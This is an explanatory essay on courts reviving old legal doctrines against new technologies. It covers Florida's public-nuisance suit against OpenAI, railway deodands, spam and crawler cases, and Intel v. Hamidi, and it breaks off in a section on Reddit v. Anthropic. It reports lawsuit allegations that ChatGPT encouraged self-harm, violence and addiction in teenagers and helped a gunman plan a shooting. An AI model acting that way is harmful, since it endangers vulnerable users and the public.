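# Reviving Old Legal Doctrines for New Technologies, and What It Predicts for AI

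## What it means to revive a legal doctrine

Reviving a legal doctrine means using a rule that lawyers had abandoned, or had used only in some other trade, against a technology the rule's makers never had in mind. Revivals tend to happen after a harmful new technology arrives and before a statute addresses it. Railways, telephone hacking, junk email, social media and chatbots have all drawn such lawsuits, mostly in the United States, with some earlier ones in England.

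In a recent example, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in the Highlands County circuit court on June 1, 2026. The last of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as public health or the use of a road. The state wants the court to find that marketing, promoting, selling and distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. English courts were hearing public nuisance cases centuries before the United States existed, usually against people who had blocked a highway or fouled the air. Florida argues that ChatGPT, a product that holds conversations, harms public health by encouraging self-harm, violence and addiction, above all among teenagers.

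### How judges make law and extend it

The attorney general can attempt this because much American law is common law, which judges make case by case, rather than statutes passed by a legislature. Tort law is mostly common law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which a court can award damages or issue an order. The most familiar is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

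The American states took most of this law from England. Dorn and Brammer (2018), in *Judicial Combat*, explain that American lawyers often treat the English common law as it stood on July 4, 1776 as part of American law, and that some states say so in a constitution or statute. Michigan's constitution of 1850 kept the common law in force until it expired by its own limits or the legislature changed it. So a rule that English judges developed for medieval fields and roads may still be valid in Michigan.

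Judges add to this stock by precedent and by analogy, and the difference matters for revivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* defines a precedent as a court's decision on a disputed point of law. Lower courts must follow it when the facts of a later case are the same in the relevant respects, even if they think it was wrong. A higher court may overrule it. A later court may also distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference in the facts and making a narrower ruling that would still have produced the same result in the earlier case.

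Where no precedent covers the facts, lawyers argue by analogy, asking a court to treat the new case like an old one because the reason for the old decision applies to both. Analogies are not binding, and their strength depends on the question. Knives are like guns if the question is about weapons, and like teaspoons if it is about cutlery. A court that finds the old reason unpersuasive can decline to extend the rule. English law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, but by the twentieth century the rule looked archaic and objectionable, and nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples. A doctrine's age can therefore count against extending it, even while courts still apply it to the cases it already covers.

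Whether an old ruling can apply to a new technology depends a good deal on how broadly a lawyer describes it. The encyclopedia's example is a case about a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer responsible to the woman who fell ill, although she had no contract with the firm. A lawyer could read the ruling as covering drinks, anything people consume, articles for human use, or anything that can injure people if made carelessly. Only the wider readings could help someone hurt by a new machine.

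New York's highest court faced that choice with the automobile. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the spokes of a defective wooden wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another firm without making the inspection that could have revealed the defect. Buick relied on precedents that limited the people to whom a manufacturer owed care, chiefly an English decision of 1842 about a mail coach. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) answered that a duty to the dealer alone made no sense, because the dealer was the one person almost certain not to ride in the car. He wrote that precedents from the age of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel, and that the principle stayed the same while the things subject to it changed. Every revival depends on some version of that idea, though Cardozo was widening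 negligence, which was already in daily use, rather than reviving an old doctrine.

### Dormant, and still in force

A doctrine is dormant when it remains formally in force but lawyers rarely use it, or use it only in a narrow field. Disuse seldom ends a rule. An extreme example is trial by battle, in which an accused person could fight the accuser to decide the case. By the thirteenth century English judges generally preferred juries, and combat became rare, but nobody repealed it. Dorn and Brammer tell how Abraham Thornton, whom a jury had acquitted of murdering Mary Ashford, faced a second proceeding after a public outcry and demanded battle. The court allowed it. His accuser, the dead woman's younger and smaller brother, declined to fight, and Thornton went free. Parliament abolished the practice in June 1819, but not every American state did. When a lawyer asked a New York court for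 trial by combat in 2016, the judge concluded that it was still available there but declined to order it.

Under the ancient doctrine of desuetude, a judge may strike out a law that has long been unenforced and openly disregarded. Johnson (2022), in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, reports that nearly all American courts have rejected the doctrine because they regard repeal as the legislature's job. As a result, an Idaho prosecutor in the late 1990s could charge eight pregnant high school girls and their boyfriends with fornication. According to an old dictionary entry on the word *Obsolete*, a statute never lapses through disuse alone, because its text is still on the books, but long disuse may count for more against an unwritten rule. A judge can therefore declare a common-law doctrine dead more easily than a statute.

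Old civil rules are less likely than old criminal laws to fall out of use. Johnson, drawing on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, attributes this to self-interest, since someone in a lawsuit will usually find the outdated rule useful.

Most of the old doctrines that lawyers now apply to new technology are still used for other purposes, so "obsolete" is too strong a word for them. Trial by battle is obsolete, but officials never stopped using public nuisance law against blocked roads and pollution. The law of common carriers, which are businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve all comers on fair terms, is also still active. Wiretapping statutes from the 1960s are still routinely used against people who tap telephones.

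### Three things that share one name

Lawyers and commentators speak of revival in three situations, and a judge has a different job in each.

The simplest kind of revival is the return of a nearly dead rule. The deodand was an English rule under which an object that had caused a person's death was forfeit to the Crown, and in the 1830s and 1840s inquest juries used it against railway companies. The rule already covered locomotives, since they are objects that can kill. The problem with such a rule is that its remedy, and the assumptions behind the remedy, date from an earlier age.

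More often, lawyers apply a narrow rule to a new field. Trespass to chattels is the tort of intentionally interfering with another person's movable property without taking it. According to *Trespass, Nuisance, and Spam*, a survey of these cases for computer scientists, it was long overshadowed by a related tort, conversion, which offered plaintiffs more money. Then in 1996, in *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek*, a court applied it to defendants whom a telephone company accused of cracking its network, usually a way to make free long-distance calls. The tort required physical contact with the property, so the court had to hold that a flow of electrons was tangible enough to count. Lawyers also extend common carriage and public nuisance by analogy, and judges ask whether the reason for the rule still applies in the new field.

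Applying an old statute to a later technology differs from reviving a common-law doctrine because the judge has to decide what the legislature's words cover. For example, plaintiffs now invoke California's 1967 wiretapping law against companies whose website chat tools record what visitors type. If the law's words cover website chat, its penalties apply, and a judge who finds the result silly has less freedom to narrow the rule than with a common-law precedent. Amending the law is up to the legislature. The categories do overlap, since Florida bases its nuisance count on both common law and two sections of the Florida Statutes.

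### Who brings these cases, and what they run into

Private plaintiffs bring many of the cases. Some are injured people and their families, some are companies protecting their computers, and some are class-action lawyers who have noticed that an old statute provides a fixed sum for each violation. They choose a doctrine mostly for what it lets them avoid proving. A plaintiff who cannot show carelessness will look for strict liability, and one who has lost no property will look for a statute that does not require such a loss. Plaintiffs also bring several claims at once. Florida, for example, pleads nuisance alongside negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, so it can lose on nuisance and still win the case.

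State attorneys general have further reasons to revive old doctrines. Florida's complaint asserts that its attorney general may bring common-law claims in the public interest, with wide discretion to judge what that interest is. Nuisance claims fit this role because the injury is to the public at large and the remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance through a court order or money to repair the harm. Florida seeks both. Most attorneys general are also elected, and they can sue without waiting for a legislature. They can also share the work with private lawyers, as Florida did with the firm Keller Postman, whose lawyers signed the complaint alongside the state's own. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that by late September the state was seeking a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

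Judges revive old doctrines in the course of deciding the cases before them, rather than by seeking them out. In *Thrifty-Tel*, no state or federal statute dealt with the hacking of telephone networks, so the court fell back on common law. *Trespass, Nuisance, and Spam* argues that this is an advantage because common law reacts faster than legislatures and often performs better. The advantage in speed is greater at the beginning of a lawsuit than at the end, since an appeal can undo a quick ruling years later.

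A standard defense is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Defendants may also move the case to federal court, and the plaintiff then seeks remand, its return to the state court where it began. OpenAI removed Florida's suit to federal court, where it went before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida had anticipated removal when it drafted its complaint, which disclaims every federal claim and cites federal children's privacy law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law. In September the federal court sent the case back because it lacked jurisdiction and because complete preemption, the rare kind that turns a state claim into a federal one, did not apply (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). OpenAI can still raise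 ordinary preemption as a defense in state court.

Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields online services from liability for content that others supply. Websites have used it to defeat many lawsuits. It is much less certain to protect chatbot operators, because they arguably produce the words themselves.

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and defendants argue that chatbot output is speech. In October 2026, a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting, in which her husband died, told a federal court that OpenAI could not use the amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, the Supreme Court has treated a state court's enforcement of tort law as government action. This weakens the suggestion in *Trespass, Nuisance,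 and Spam* that a private common-law suit would probably not raise the First Amendment issue because it involves no government action.

Defendants also argue that new technology is a matter for legislatures, which can hold hearings and weigh interests that no party to a lawsuit represents. Similar respect for legislatures leads American courts to keep criminal laws in force even when they are no longer enforced. Dickinson (2026) argues instead, in *Law Proofing the Future*, that early statutes on new technology entrench incumbents and become brittle, and that general-purpose common law is better suited to governing AI.

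### Five tests for a revival

A court can accept a doctrine without anything changing outside court, and a doctrine that fails in court can still prompt a legislature to act. Five questions distinguish these outcomes.

1. Did courts accept the revival, and did it survive appeal? Early victories are weak evidence. Intel won an injunction on a theory of trespass to chattels against Ken Hamidi, a former employee who had sent over 30,000 critical emails to its staff, and the California Supreme Court then overturned it. Settlements are weaker evidence still, since the parties may settle before any judge has ruled on the doctrine.

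2. Did it reach the actual harm? Hamidi's emails did not damage or slow Intel's computers. What suffered was morale and working time, and a tort about property was a poor instrument for that.

3. Did conduct change, or did victims receive money? An Ohio court first held that spam could be a trespass in 1997. By the estimate in *Trespass, Nuisance, and Spam*, spammers sent about a trillion messages in 2004. There might have been more without the lawsuits, but the doctrine plainly did not stop the practice.

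4. What side effects did it have? Before the *Hamidi* ruling, critics feared that trespass was turning into a right to block any message the recipient disliked. An old rule is also open to whoever picks it up next. Johnson describes a New Jersey police officer who in 2018 used a century-old law requiring bells on bicycles to stop a Black cyclist he thought suspicious.

5. Did it last, or did a statute replace it? Replacement can be a rebuke, or it can mean that the lawsuits prodded a legislature into taking over the job. Parliament's answer to Abraham Thornton was a rebuke. Congress's answer to spam, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, is harder to classify, because it prohibited fraudulent messages and let senders of honest junk email carry on until each recipient opted out.

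## The deodand against the early railways, 1830s to 1846

The deodand was already an old rule when royal officials wrote it down in the 1270s, almost six centuries before inquest juries used it against the railways. The word comes from the Latin for "to be given to God" and referred to both the rule and the forfeited thing, which could be an animal or any movable object. After a sudden death, a local official, the coroner, held an inquest with a jury. If the jury declared something a deodand, the owner forfeited it to the Crown, or to a local lord or town that held the Crown's right, and the proceeds were meant for pious causes. In practice, the jury valued the thing and the owner generally paid that amount, though historians' sources differ on whether the owner could insist on paying instead of giving up the thing.

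### How the medieval rule worked

The owner's fault did not matter in law. Lord Campbell, the judge and politician who led the campaign against the rule, told the House of Lords in 1845 that if another man took his sword without permission and killed someone with it, the sword was forfeit. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he also explained that movement affected what was forfeit. If a man climbing a stationary wagon fell from its wheel and died, the owner lost only the wheel, but if the wagon was moving, the owner lost the wagon, the horses and the load. A ship was forfeit when a man fell from it into fresh water, but not into salt water.

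Medieval juries had softened these rules by choosing what to blame. Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, describes a 1377 inquest on a man killed by a mill, where the jury declared only the moving part a deodand and valued it at three shillings. In 1386 an epileptic boy fell from a ship onto rocks, and the jury blamed the rocks, worth fourpence. Other juries were harsher, or the collecting officials greedier. In 1381 the House of Commons complained that the forfeiture of ships was discouraging people from building them. The king preferred to keep the right and waive it case by case.

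Historians disagree about how far the rule had faded before the railways. In the traditional account, juries used it most in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and it gradually disappeared between the sixteenth and the eighteenth. But Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* reports that the historian Teresa Sutton found substantial deodands in eighteenth-century Yorkshire. By the early nineteenth century, many deodands were token sums. In October 1837, a two-ton log killed Terence McGrady at the canal basin in Carlisle, leaving his widow and three young children nearly destitute. According to Crimes of the Centuries' *Deodands* (2020), the jury set a "nominal" deodand, none of which would have gone to the family, and then joined the coroner in raising a subscription for them.

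Deodands sometimes went to the victim's family. In London in 1825, the widow of a hairdresser killed by a coach and horses received a deodand of £50. Whoever held the right to the money could give it to the family but did not have to.

### Why families could not sue

The relatives of someone killed through another's carelessness had no claim of their own. The leading case was *Baker v Bolton and others* (1808). A stagecoach overturned, bruising a man and injuring his wife so badly that she died about a month later. The judge, Lord Ellenborough, told the jury that it could compensate the husband for his bruises, and for his distress and the loss of his wife's company until she died. He could recover nothing for the time after her death, because a civil court did not treat the death of a human being as an injury.

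It was cheaper for a railway company to kill a passenger than to maim one. Campbell teased the Lord Chancellor about this in a May 1846 debate recorded in Hansard, saying that a railway company would be very sorry to break the Chancellor's leg, because the Chancellor could sue, but would not care a farthing if he died. An injured man's claim also ended if he died during the lawsuit, and his family had to pay the legal costs.

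The anomaly could appear within a single accident. Dr. Carpue was hurt in an October 1841 accident on the Brighton Railway that killed his servants. He sued the company and won, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020). Under the rule in *Baker*, the servants' families could not sue over the deaths.

An inquest jury could still impose a deodand without a lawsuit or a lawyer. Juries began by using deodands against steamships and workplaces as well as railways. In 1833 one jury apparently obtained support for John Skinner's widow by threatening a shipowner with a deodand. That same year a jury imposed what seems to be the first railway deodand, only £2, after wagons of sand killed a girl named Jane Hazell. By 1840 awards against railways had climbed to £500, £800 and then £2,000. The companies almost always sent lawyers and at least one director to these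 inquests.

### Sonning Cutting, December 1841

Shortly before seven in the morning on December 24, 1841, a Great Western Railway goods train from London to Bristol ran into earth that had slid onto the track in a deep cutting at Sonning, near Reading. The train was also carrying about 38 passengers, most of them poor, in third-class carriages between the engine's tender and the heavily loaded wagons. When the engine left the rails and slowed abruptly, the wagons crushed the carriages. Eight people died at the scene and a ninth in hospital six days later. Most of the dead were stonemasons who worked in London and were going home for Christmas.

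The main inquest met at an inn near the cutting on December 28. The company's chairman and its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, attended. Witnesses had seen the bank bulging and slipping about two weeks earlier. A railway employee said his men had drained the slip and kept watch at night, but the watch had stopped once they had repaired the bank. Brunel replied that the fatal slip was a new one, close to the first. He defended putting the passengers at the front by arguing that a following train might run into the rear.

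The jury returned a verdict of accidental death and set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. The coroner refused to give its reasons, but it later emerged that the jurors blamed the company for placing the passengers so near the engine and not keeping a sufficient watch. A second jury, at Reading, considered the ninth death, added £100 and recommended that companies place passengers farther from the engine. The total of £1,100 was worth about £99,000 in 2025 money.

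If anyone had a right to the money, it was Robert Palmer, a member of Parliament and the local lord of the manor. *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would get £100 each, and Palmer received petitions from them. He wrote to the paper that it was doubtful whether the deodand was his, and too early to say how it would be distributed. The higher court then overturned both awards. Sutton found no payment to Palmer in the company's accounts, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

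### How the judges defeated the juries

The Court of Queen's Bench, which reviewed inquests, rejected many large deodands in the same period. Campbell said in 1845 that for ten years it had "almost invariably" done so when juries used the deodand to punish negligence. He explained that the old rule covered accidental deaths. If a jury's written findings described gross negligence, the death amounted to manslaughter, and the jury should have accused the person responsible instead of fining the owner of the train. A jury therefore weakened its award by explaining clearly why the company deserved to pay.

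Even a carefully drafted deodand could fail in court. In a July 1846 speech to the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard, Thomas Wakley described one of his own cases. Wakley was a radical politician who had founded the medical journal *The Lancet* and served as a coroner in Middlesex. After a fatal accident on the London and Birmingham Railway, the jury learned that the company had kept on one of the men responsible despite earlier gross misconduct, and set a deodand of £2,000. Wakley had solicitors draw up the findings, which the Attorney General revised and a leading barrister approved without changes. The Queen's Bench still threw out the award and, Wakley said, treated the document as almost worse than waste paper.

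Some awards survived review, including one that the Grand Junction Railway had challenged in 1839, but the Crown collected little. In an August 1846 debate recorded in Hansard, one member put its income from deodands at £700 or £800 a year, less than the Sonning jury alone had tried to impose. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, said in the same debate that the right was worth little because the Queen's Bench had quashed recent awards in almost every case.

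### The two Acts of 1846

Parliament was slow to respond. In February 1842, two months after Sonning, an MP named Ewart asked whether the government would change the law that compensated injured passengers but not the families of those killed, and whether it would alter the law of deodands. Hansard records that the Attorney General replied that he knew of no such plan.

In 1845 Campbell brought in a bill to abolish deodands, and another peer, Lord Lyttelton, sponsored a separate bill to let the families of people killed sue. Campbell thought the deodand absurd, but he would not abolish it without Lyttelton's bill, because fear of a deodand was some check on railway directors and coach owners. Lord Denman, the chief justice whose court had been quashing the awards, agreed. He called deodands the only existing security against deaths from reckless conduct and took that as a strong argument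 for Lyttelton's bill.

Both bills failed that session, and Campbell reintroduced them in 1846. In the Commons, a member named Wortley objected that the deodand gave the poor cheap and ready compensation, while a lawsuit might leave them with a claim only against a penniless railway servant. His proposal for a committee to study the whole subject lost by 51 votes to 6. The Attorney General, Sir John Jervis, had said in July that it was "very desirable" for deodands to help the families of the dead. By August he had concluded that redirecting the money to them would bring demands for compensation from the lords of manors who were entitled to it. He also pointed out that a deodand was based on the value of the object, not the family's loss.

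The Deodands Act received royal assent on August 18, 1846, and abolished the practice. The *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, often called Lord Campbell's Act, followed eight days later. It made anyone who caused a death by a wrongful act, neglect or default liable in damages to the victim's close relatives, provided the victim could have sued had he lived. The dead person's estate brought the claim, and the jury divided the money among the family. Hansard records Campbell telling the Lords that he expected juries to award enough to teach a careless railway company "a proper lesson".

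The new right was far narrower in practice than it sounded. Families had to prove fault and show a financial loss, and many could not afford the legal steps required before the estate could sue. Railway passengers' families brought more claims, and companies complained that juries were too generous to them. Workers' families fared badly, because judges held that an employee had accepted the dangers of the job by taking it. A mines inspector wrote in 1853 that, however gross the neglect, "all interests are arrayed against the survivors."

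### What historians make of the ending

Elisabeth Cawthon, who has studied inquests on workplace deaths in these years, attributes the deodand's abolition to railway lobbying. She writes that outraged lawyers, employers and judges together got Parliament to listen. In her book, *Job Accidents and the Law in England's Early Railway Age*, she also points to lawmakers' anger at medical coroners, especially Wakley. Butler follows her in calling the abolition largely the work of railway interests.

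The debates support this only in part. Campbell expected railway companies to fight his measures in the Commons, and in April 1846, according to Hansard, he said that a single company could muster eighty votes there. The companies probably wanted to be rid of deodands but feared lawsuits by families. They were already winning against deodands in court, so abolition saved them less money than the juries' awards suggest. Wakley himself wanted the law changed, and voted with the majority against Wortley.

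In a 1967 article on the move from deodands to claims by dependents, Harry Smith argued that the deodand was slowly and haphazardly becoming a form of compensation. He also thought juries had little choice about large awards, because the whole train had moved to cause the death and they could hardly pretend that it was cheap. Kirton-Darling answers that juries had always been free to blame one part or set a low value, as the jury in Jane Hazell's case did. On this view the large sums were deliberate, and Parliament took away a way local people had held companies to account. Donal Nolan defends the 1846 compensation law in a chapter whose abstract appears in Legal History Blog's *Nolan on the Fatal Accidents Act* (2017). He calls the law a pragmatic and rational answer to wrongful death and most criticism of it groundless.

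Even Kirton-Darling, the writer most sympathetic to the deodand, does not suggest that it paid victims reliably. Its effect on Parliament is easier to establish. The common law would have allowed no action for a death even without the deodand, and Scottish and French law already offered a model for filling that gap. But Parliament could not abolish the deodand without asking what would then restrain the railways, and Campbell and Denman used that question to press for the compensation Act. The gap persisted elsewhere. In 1848 the Massachusetts court in *Carey v. Berkshire Railroad* relied on *Baker v Bolton* in holding that the common law allowed no action for a death.

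### Civil forfeiture in the United States

The deodand never became part of American common law, but the idea of proceeding against a guilty object survived in civil forfeiture. The government sues the property itself, and the owner can lose it without being convicted of a crime. These forfeitures rest on statutes, many modeled on English customs and shipping laws, and American judges have cited the deodand as a historical parallel.

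In *Goldsmith-Grant Co. v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court noted the resemblance to the deodand when it upheld the forfeiture of a car used to carry untaxed liquor, although the dealer who still held title knew nothing of the crime. The Court discussed the deodand again in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), when it let Puerto Rico keep a leased yacht on which police had found marijuana, although the owner was again not at fault. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Court used the same history in owners' favor. It cited the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who had justified the deodand partly as a punishment for negligent owners, and held that the Constitution's ban on excessive fines applies to civil forfeitures that serve to punish.

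## Trespass to chattels, from junk email to AI crawlers

Like the deodand, trespass to chattels is an old English rule about movable objects, but it protects an object's owner instead of charging the owner for a death the object caused. It applies when someone intentionally interferes with the object without the owner's consent, and the owner has to show that the interference caused harm. The object can be a horse, a car or, since the 1990s, a computer server.

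### The harm requirement

Most of the computer cases have depended on whether there was harm. American judges usually start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under its section 218, a person is liable for taking movable property from its owner, for impairing its "condition, quality, or value", for preventing its use for a substantial time, or for injuring the owner or something else in which the owner has a legal interest. An owner may use reasonable force to stop a harmless touch but cannot collect even token damages for it. Land gets more protection, since someone who walks across a field without permission commits a trespass even if they do no damage.

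Some very early cases treated any interference with movable property, however slight, as a trespass. Prosser and Keeton, the standard American treatise on torts, found surprisingly little authority on what happens if someone merely lays hands on another person's horse or sits in his car. Few owners went to court over such things, and those whose property had been seriously interfered with could sue for conversion instead. The California Court of Appeal (2001) still called the tort "somewhat arcane" and said it had fallen out of use, in a ruling that applied it to email.

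### From telephone lines to auction listings

The revival began with a telephone case, *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), in which the defendants used an automated dialing program to search a phone company's system for authorization codes. Once the court accepted electronic signals as physical contact, it could easily find harm, because the program tied up the system and some subscribers could not get a line.

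The next year a federal court in Ohio applied the tort to junk email. CompuServe, a large online service, sued Cyber Promotions, which was sending bulk advertisements to CompuServe's subscribers and had ignored demands to stop. A CompuServe witness testified that the mailings placed "a tremendous burden" on the equipment by using up disk space and processing power. The judge held that this made the machines less valuable to CompuServe even though nothing had broken. The judge also counted as harm the goodwill CompuServe lost when subscribers complained and some cancelled. Hotmail and America Online won similar rulings in 1998. The defendants in America Online's two cases had allegedly sent more than 60 million messages in ten months in one case and 92 million in seven months in the other.

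*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) extended the tort from sending messages to copying data. Bidder's Edge ran a site where shoppers could compare listings from several auction houses. Its robot queried eBay's site about 100,000 times a day, between 1 and 2 percent of the requests eBay received and a slightly smaller share of the data it sent. eBay compared this to an army of 100,000 robots a day entering a shop to check the prices. The judge rejected the comparison and held that neither the robot's unwanted presence nor the small extra cost of serving it justified an injunction. He granted one because other companies would do the same if the court let Bidder's Edge continue, and together they could slow eBay's site or shut out its customers.

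Another court took the same approach in *Register.com v. Verio*. Register.com sold domain names (website addresses), and Verio's robot searched its database of new registrations for sales leads. Register.com could not measure the burden on its computers. In 2000, the district court relied on the belief of a Register.com officer that every internet business would do the same if Verio's searches were lawful. A federal appeals court upheld the district court's injunction in 2004, again citing the likelihood of imitators. By contrast, the judge in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* (2000) refused to find a trespass, because the robot's use of the site was very small and there was no sign of others joining in.

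By December 2001 the harm requirement had nearly disappeared. In *Oyster Software v. Forms Processing*, a federal magistrate judge read the *eBay* decision to mean that any unauthorized use of a computer was enough for trespass. The defendant had copied the hidden labels that search engines use to identify what a website is about.

### Intel v. Hamidi

The California Supreme Court, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), restored the requirement by four votes to three. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, ran a group of current and former employees critical of the company. Over 21 months he sent six mass emails to Intel staff, each to thousands of addresses and some perhaps to as many as 35,000. A dissenting judge put the total at up to 200,000 messages. Hamidi warned employees that Intel's employment practices endangered their careers and suggested they consider working elsewhere.

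Hamidi got the addresses from a floppy disk sent to him anonymously, and he did not break into anything. He removed anyone who asked from his mailing list. Intel tried to block the messages, but he got around the blocks by sending from different computers. In March 1998 Intel told him in writing to stop, but he sent another mailing in September.

Intel sued for trespass and nuisance, then dropped the nuisance claim and its demand for damages, seeking only an order to stop the emails. The trial court granted the order without a trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld it. The Supreme Court reversed both rulings because Intel could show no damage, slowdown or cost of delivery. The emails briefly occupied some memory and processing power, but an owner who has not lost possession must show a loss of use that lasted long enough for a court to estimate the harm.

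Intel's better argument was that employees had wasted time reading and discussing the emails. It pointed out that the CompuServe court had counted lost goodwill as harm. The California majority doubted that goodwill belonged in this tort at all, but said Intel would lose even if it did. CompuServe's customers were annoyed because the volume of spam made their email service worse, while Intel's workers were distracted by what Hamidi's messages said. Other torts, such as defamation and interference with contract, cover harmful words. Intel also could not claim its employees' time as property, because employees are not chattels. The time its technicians spent blocking the emails did not count either, because any plaintiff could then create an injury by trying to prevent one.

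The majority did not overrule the earlier cases, which mostly came from federal courts, but explained them as involving actual or threatened interference with how a computer system worked. It called the *Oyster* reading wrong under California law. It accepted that a court could consider a real prospect that others would imitate a defendant, but nobody had suggested that enough disgruntled engineers would follow Hamidi's example to burden Intel's servers.

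Much of the judges' disagreement took the form of competing comparisons. The majority compared Intel to someone who receives an unpleasant letter and claims that it injured the mailbox. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting, imagined a political candidate who sprays a slogan in water-soluble paint on the bumpers of a rival's campaign cars. She thought the rival could surely have the painting stopped, even though the cars run as well as before. She also compared Intel's system to a toothbrush and a mooring buoy. The majority replied that such comparisons obscured the plain fact that Hamidi had used communications equipment to communicate.

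In *Analog Analogies*, Brady and Stern (2023) argue that the two sides were disagreeing about the old tort as much as about email. Before servers existed, courts had already left unsettled when an owner can get an order against contact that leaves no lasting physical effect. Brown's painted bumper is therefore a hard case for the majority, but her comparison fits a vandal better than someone sending mail to a system built to receive it.

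### Whether a server is like land

Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked the court to avoid the problem by treating servers like land. Writing on behalf of several industry groups, he proposed a rule that would have made any unauthorized entry a trespass, even if it caused no harm. He expected companies to keep allowing most email, searching and linking because they profit from it. If an owner objected, the two sides could negotiate a price.

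Mark Lemley, then at Berkeley, replied to Epstein on behalf of a group of professors of intellectual property and computer law. He argued that Epstein's rule would require hundreds of millions of internet users to get advance permission from the owner of every server their messages passed through, and that anyone who followed a link that a website's owner disliked would be trespassing. Dan Hunter of the University of Pennsylvania said that if a university banned jokes from its email system, a friend who emailed him a cartoon there would commit a tort. Dan Burk, whose article *The Trouble with Trespass* supplied several of the majority's arguments, objected to "impairment by content", the idea that an unwelcome message damages the machine that carries it. Lawrence Lessig, at Stanford, argued that eBay itself owed much of its value to an open network, which would lose value as each site imposed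 its own rules on entry.

The court said it did not need to decide who was right, and that it would be rash to adopt Epstein's rule when the experts were so divided. It left the question to the legislature. It also noted that the comparison with land would not have helped Intel, because in California an intangible intrusion on land, such as an electromagnetic wave, is a trespass only if it causes physical damage.

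These objections are strongest for ordinary email, where a rule requiring permission would burden everybody. They are weaker for a commercial robot that visits a site thousands of times a day, because its operator is easier to find and can afford to negotiate. The court did not need to distinguish the two situations, and its harm rule now applies to both.

### Spam after the lawsuits

*Hamidi* left internet providers free to sue bulk mailers, whose messages could overload a system. Those suits had not stopped spam from growing. The court cited an April 2003 newspaper report that bulk commercial email made up about 45 percent of all email.

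Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act later that year. It let recipients opt out of honest advertising and gave internet providers, but not recipients, the right to sue. The Act overrode state laws aimed specifically at commercial email, except those against fraud, and left general state law, including trespass, in place. Its rule was weaker than the trespass injunctions some providers had been winning in court, which could stop honest advertising as well as fraud.

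Neither approach did much to reduce spam. According to *Trespass, Nuisance, and Spam*, the Act had little success, partly because many people never bother to opt out. The article's rough figures for 2004 suggest why lawsuits did no better. Sending a message cost about three hundredths of a cent, so senders spent around $300 million that year, while recipients lost time worth about $21.6 billion. Spammers with costs that low can survive many injunctions, and others can replace the few who are driven out. Email providers eventually got further with filters, which hide most spam but do not stop people from sending it.

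The same article recommended nuisance over trespass because it lets a judge weigh an activity's costs against its benefits. Spam would do badly on that test. About 4.7 million American adults bought something from a spam message in 2004, and each would have to value the purchases at $4,659 for the benefits to outweigh the costs. At the time, no court had applied nuisance to spam.

### How much load counts as harm

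Website owners now use the tort against crawlers, the programs AI companies run to collect web text for training models or answering users' questions. The early cases do not set a percentage of server load at which copying becomes a trespass.

Suppose a discussion forum can serve 12 million page requests a day, or 500,000 an hour, and its human visitors make 10 million a day. An AI company's crawler adds 100,000 requests a day, about 1 percent of the total, the low end of Bidder's Edge's share of requests at eBay. The forum still has spare capacity, so nobody waits longer for a page. If an average page is half a megabyte and the forum pays five cents per gigabyte to deliver it, the crawler costs it $2.50 a day, or a little over $900 a year.

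A trespass claim on these facts would be weak in California. The forum does have an invoice as evidence of extra cost, while the *Hamidi* majority pointed out that Intel could not show any extra cost of delivery. But the *eBay* judge thought such costs too small to justify an injunction.

The forum has a stronger case if it can show that other AI companies are likely to do the same. Twenty crawlers of this size would add 2 million requests a day and use up its remaining capacity, and a twenty-first would start to crowd out visitors. Under the *eBay* reasoning, a judge could stop the first crawler while it accounts for only 1 percent of traffic.

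Timing matters too. If the crawler makes all 100,000 requests in an hour when visitors are making 450,000, then 50,000 requests fail or have to wait. The crawler's share of the day's traffic is still 1 percent, but people lose service, as the telephone subscribers did in *Thrifty-Tel*. Courts therefore ask whether anyone else lost the use of the system or probably would, and a percentage is only evidence on that question.

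The *eBay* judge relied on a prediction that other companies would imitate the defendant's crawling, which was speculative in 2000. Many AI companies now run crawlers at once, so a website can present its own traffic logs, whereas eBay could offer only a forecast. A trespass claim based on such logs is probably the strongest that *Hamidi* allows.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, lost on the same claim before Reddit tried it. X had sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites and sells the data. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case in May 2024, in part because X had not adequately alleged that the scraping impaired its servers. The judge also held that letting X keep others from copying its users' posts, which the users own and X has only a non-exclusive license to, would give X more control than the federal Copyright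 Act allows.

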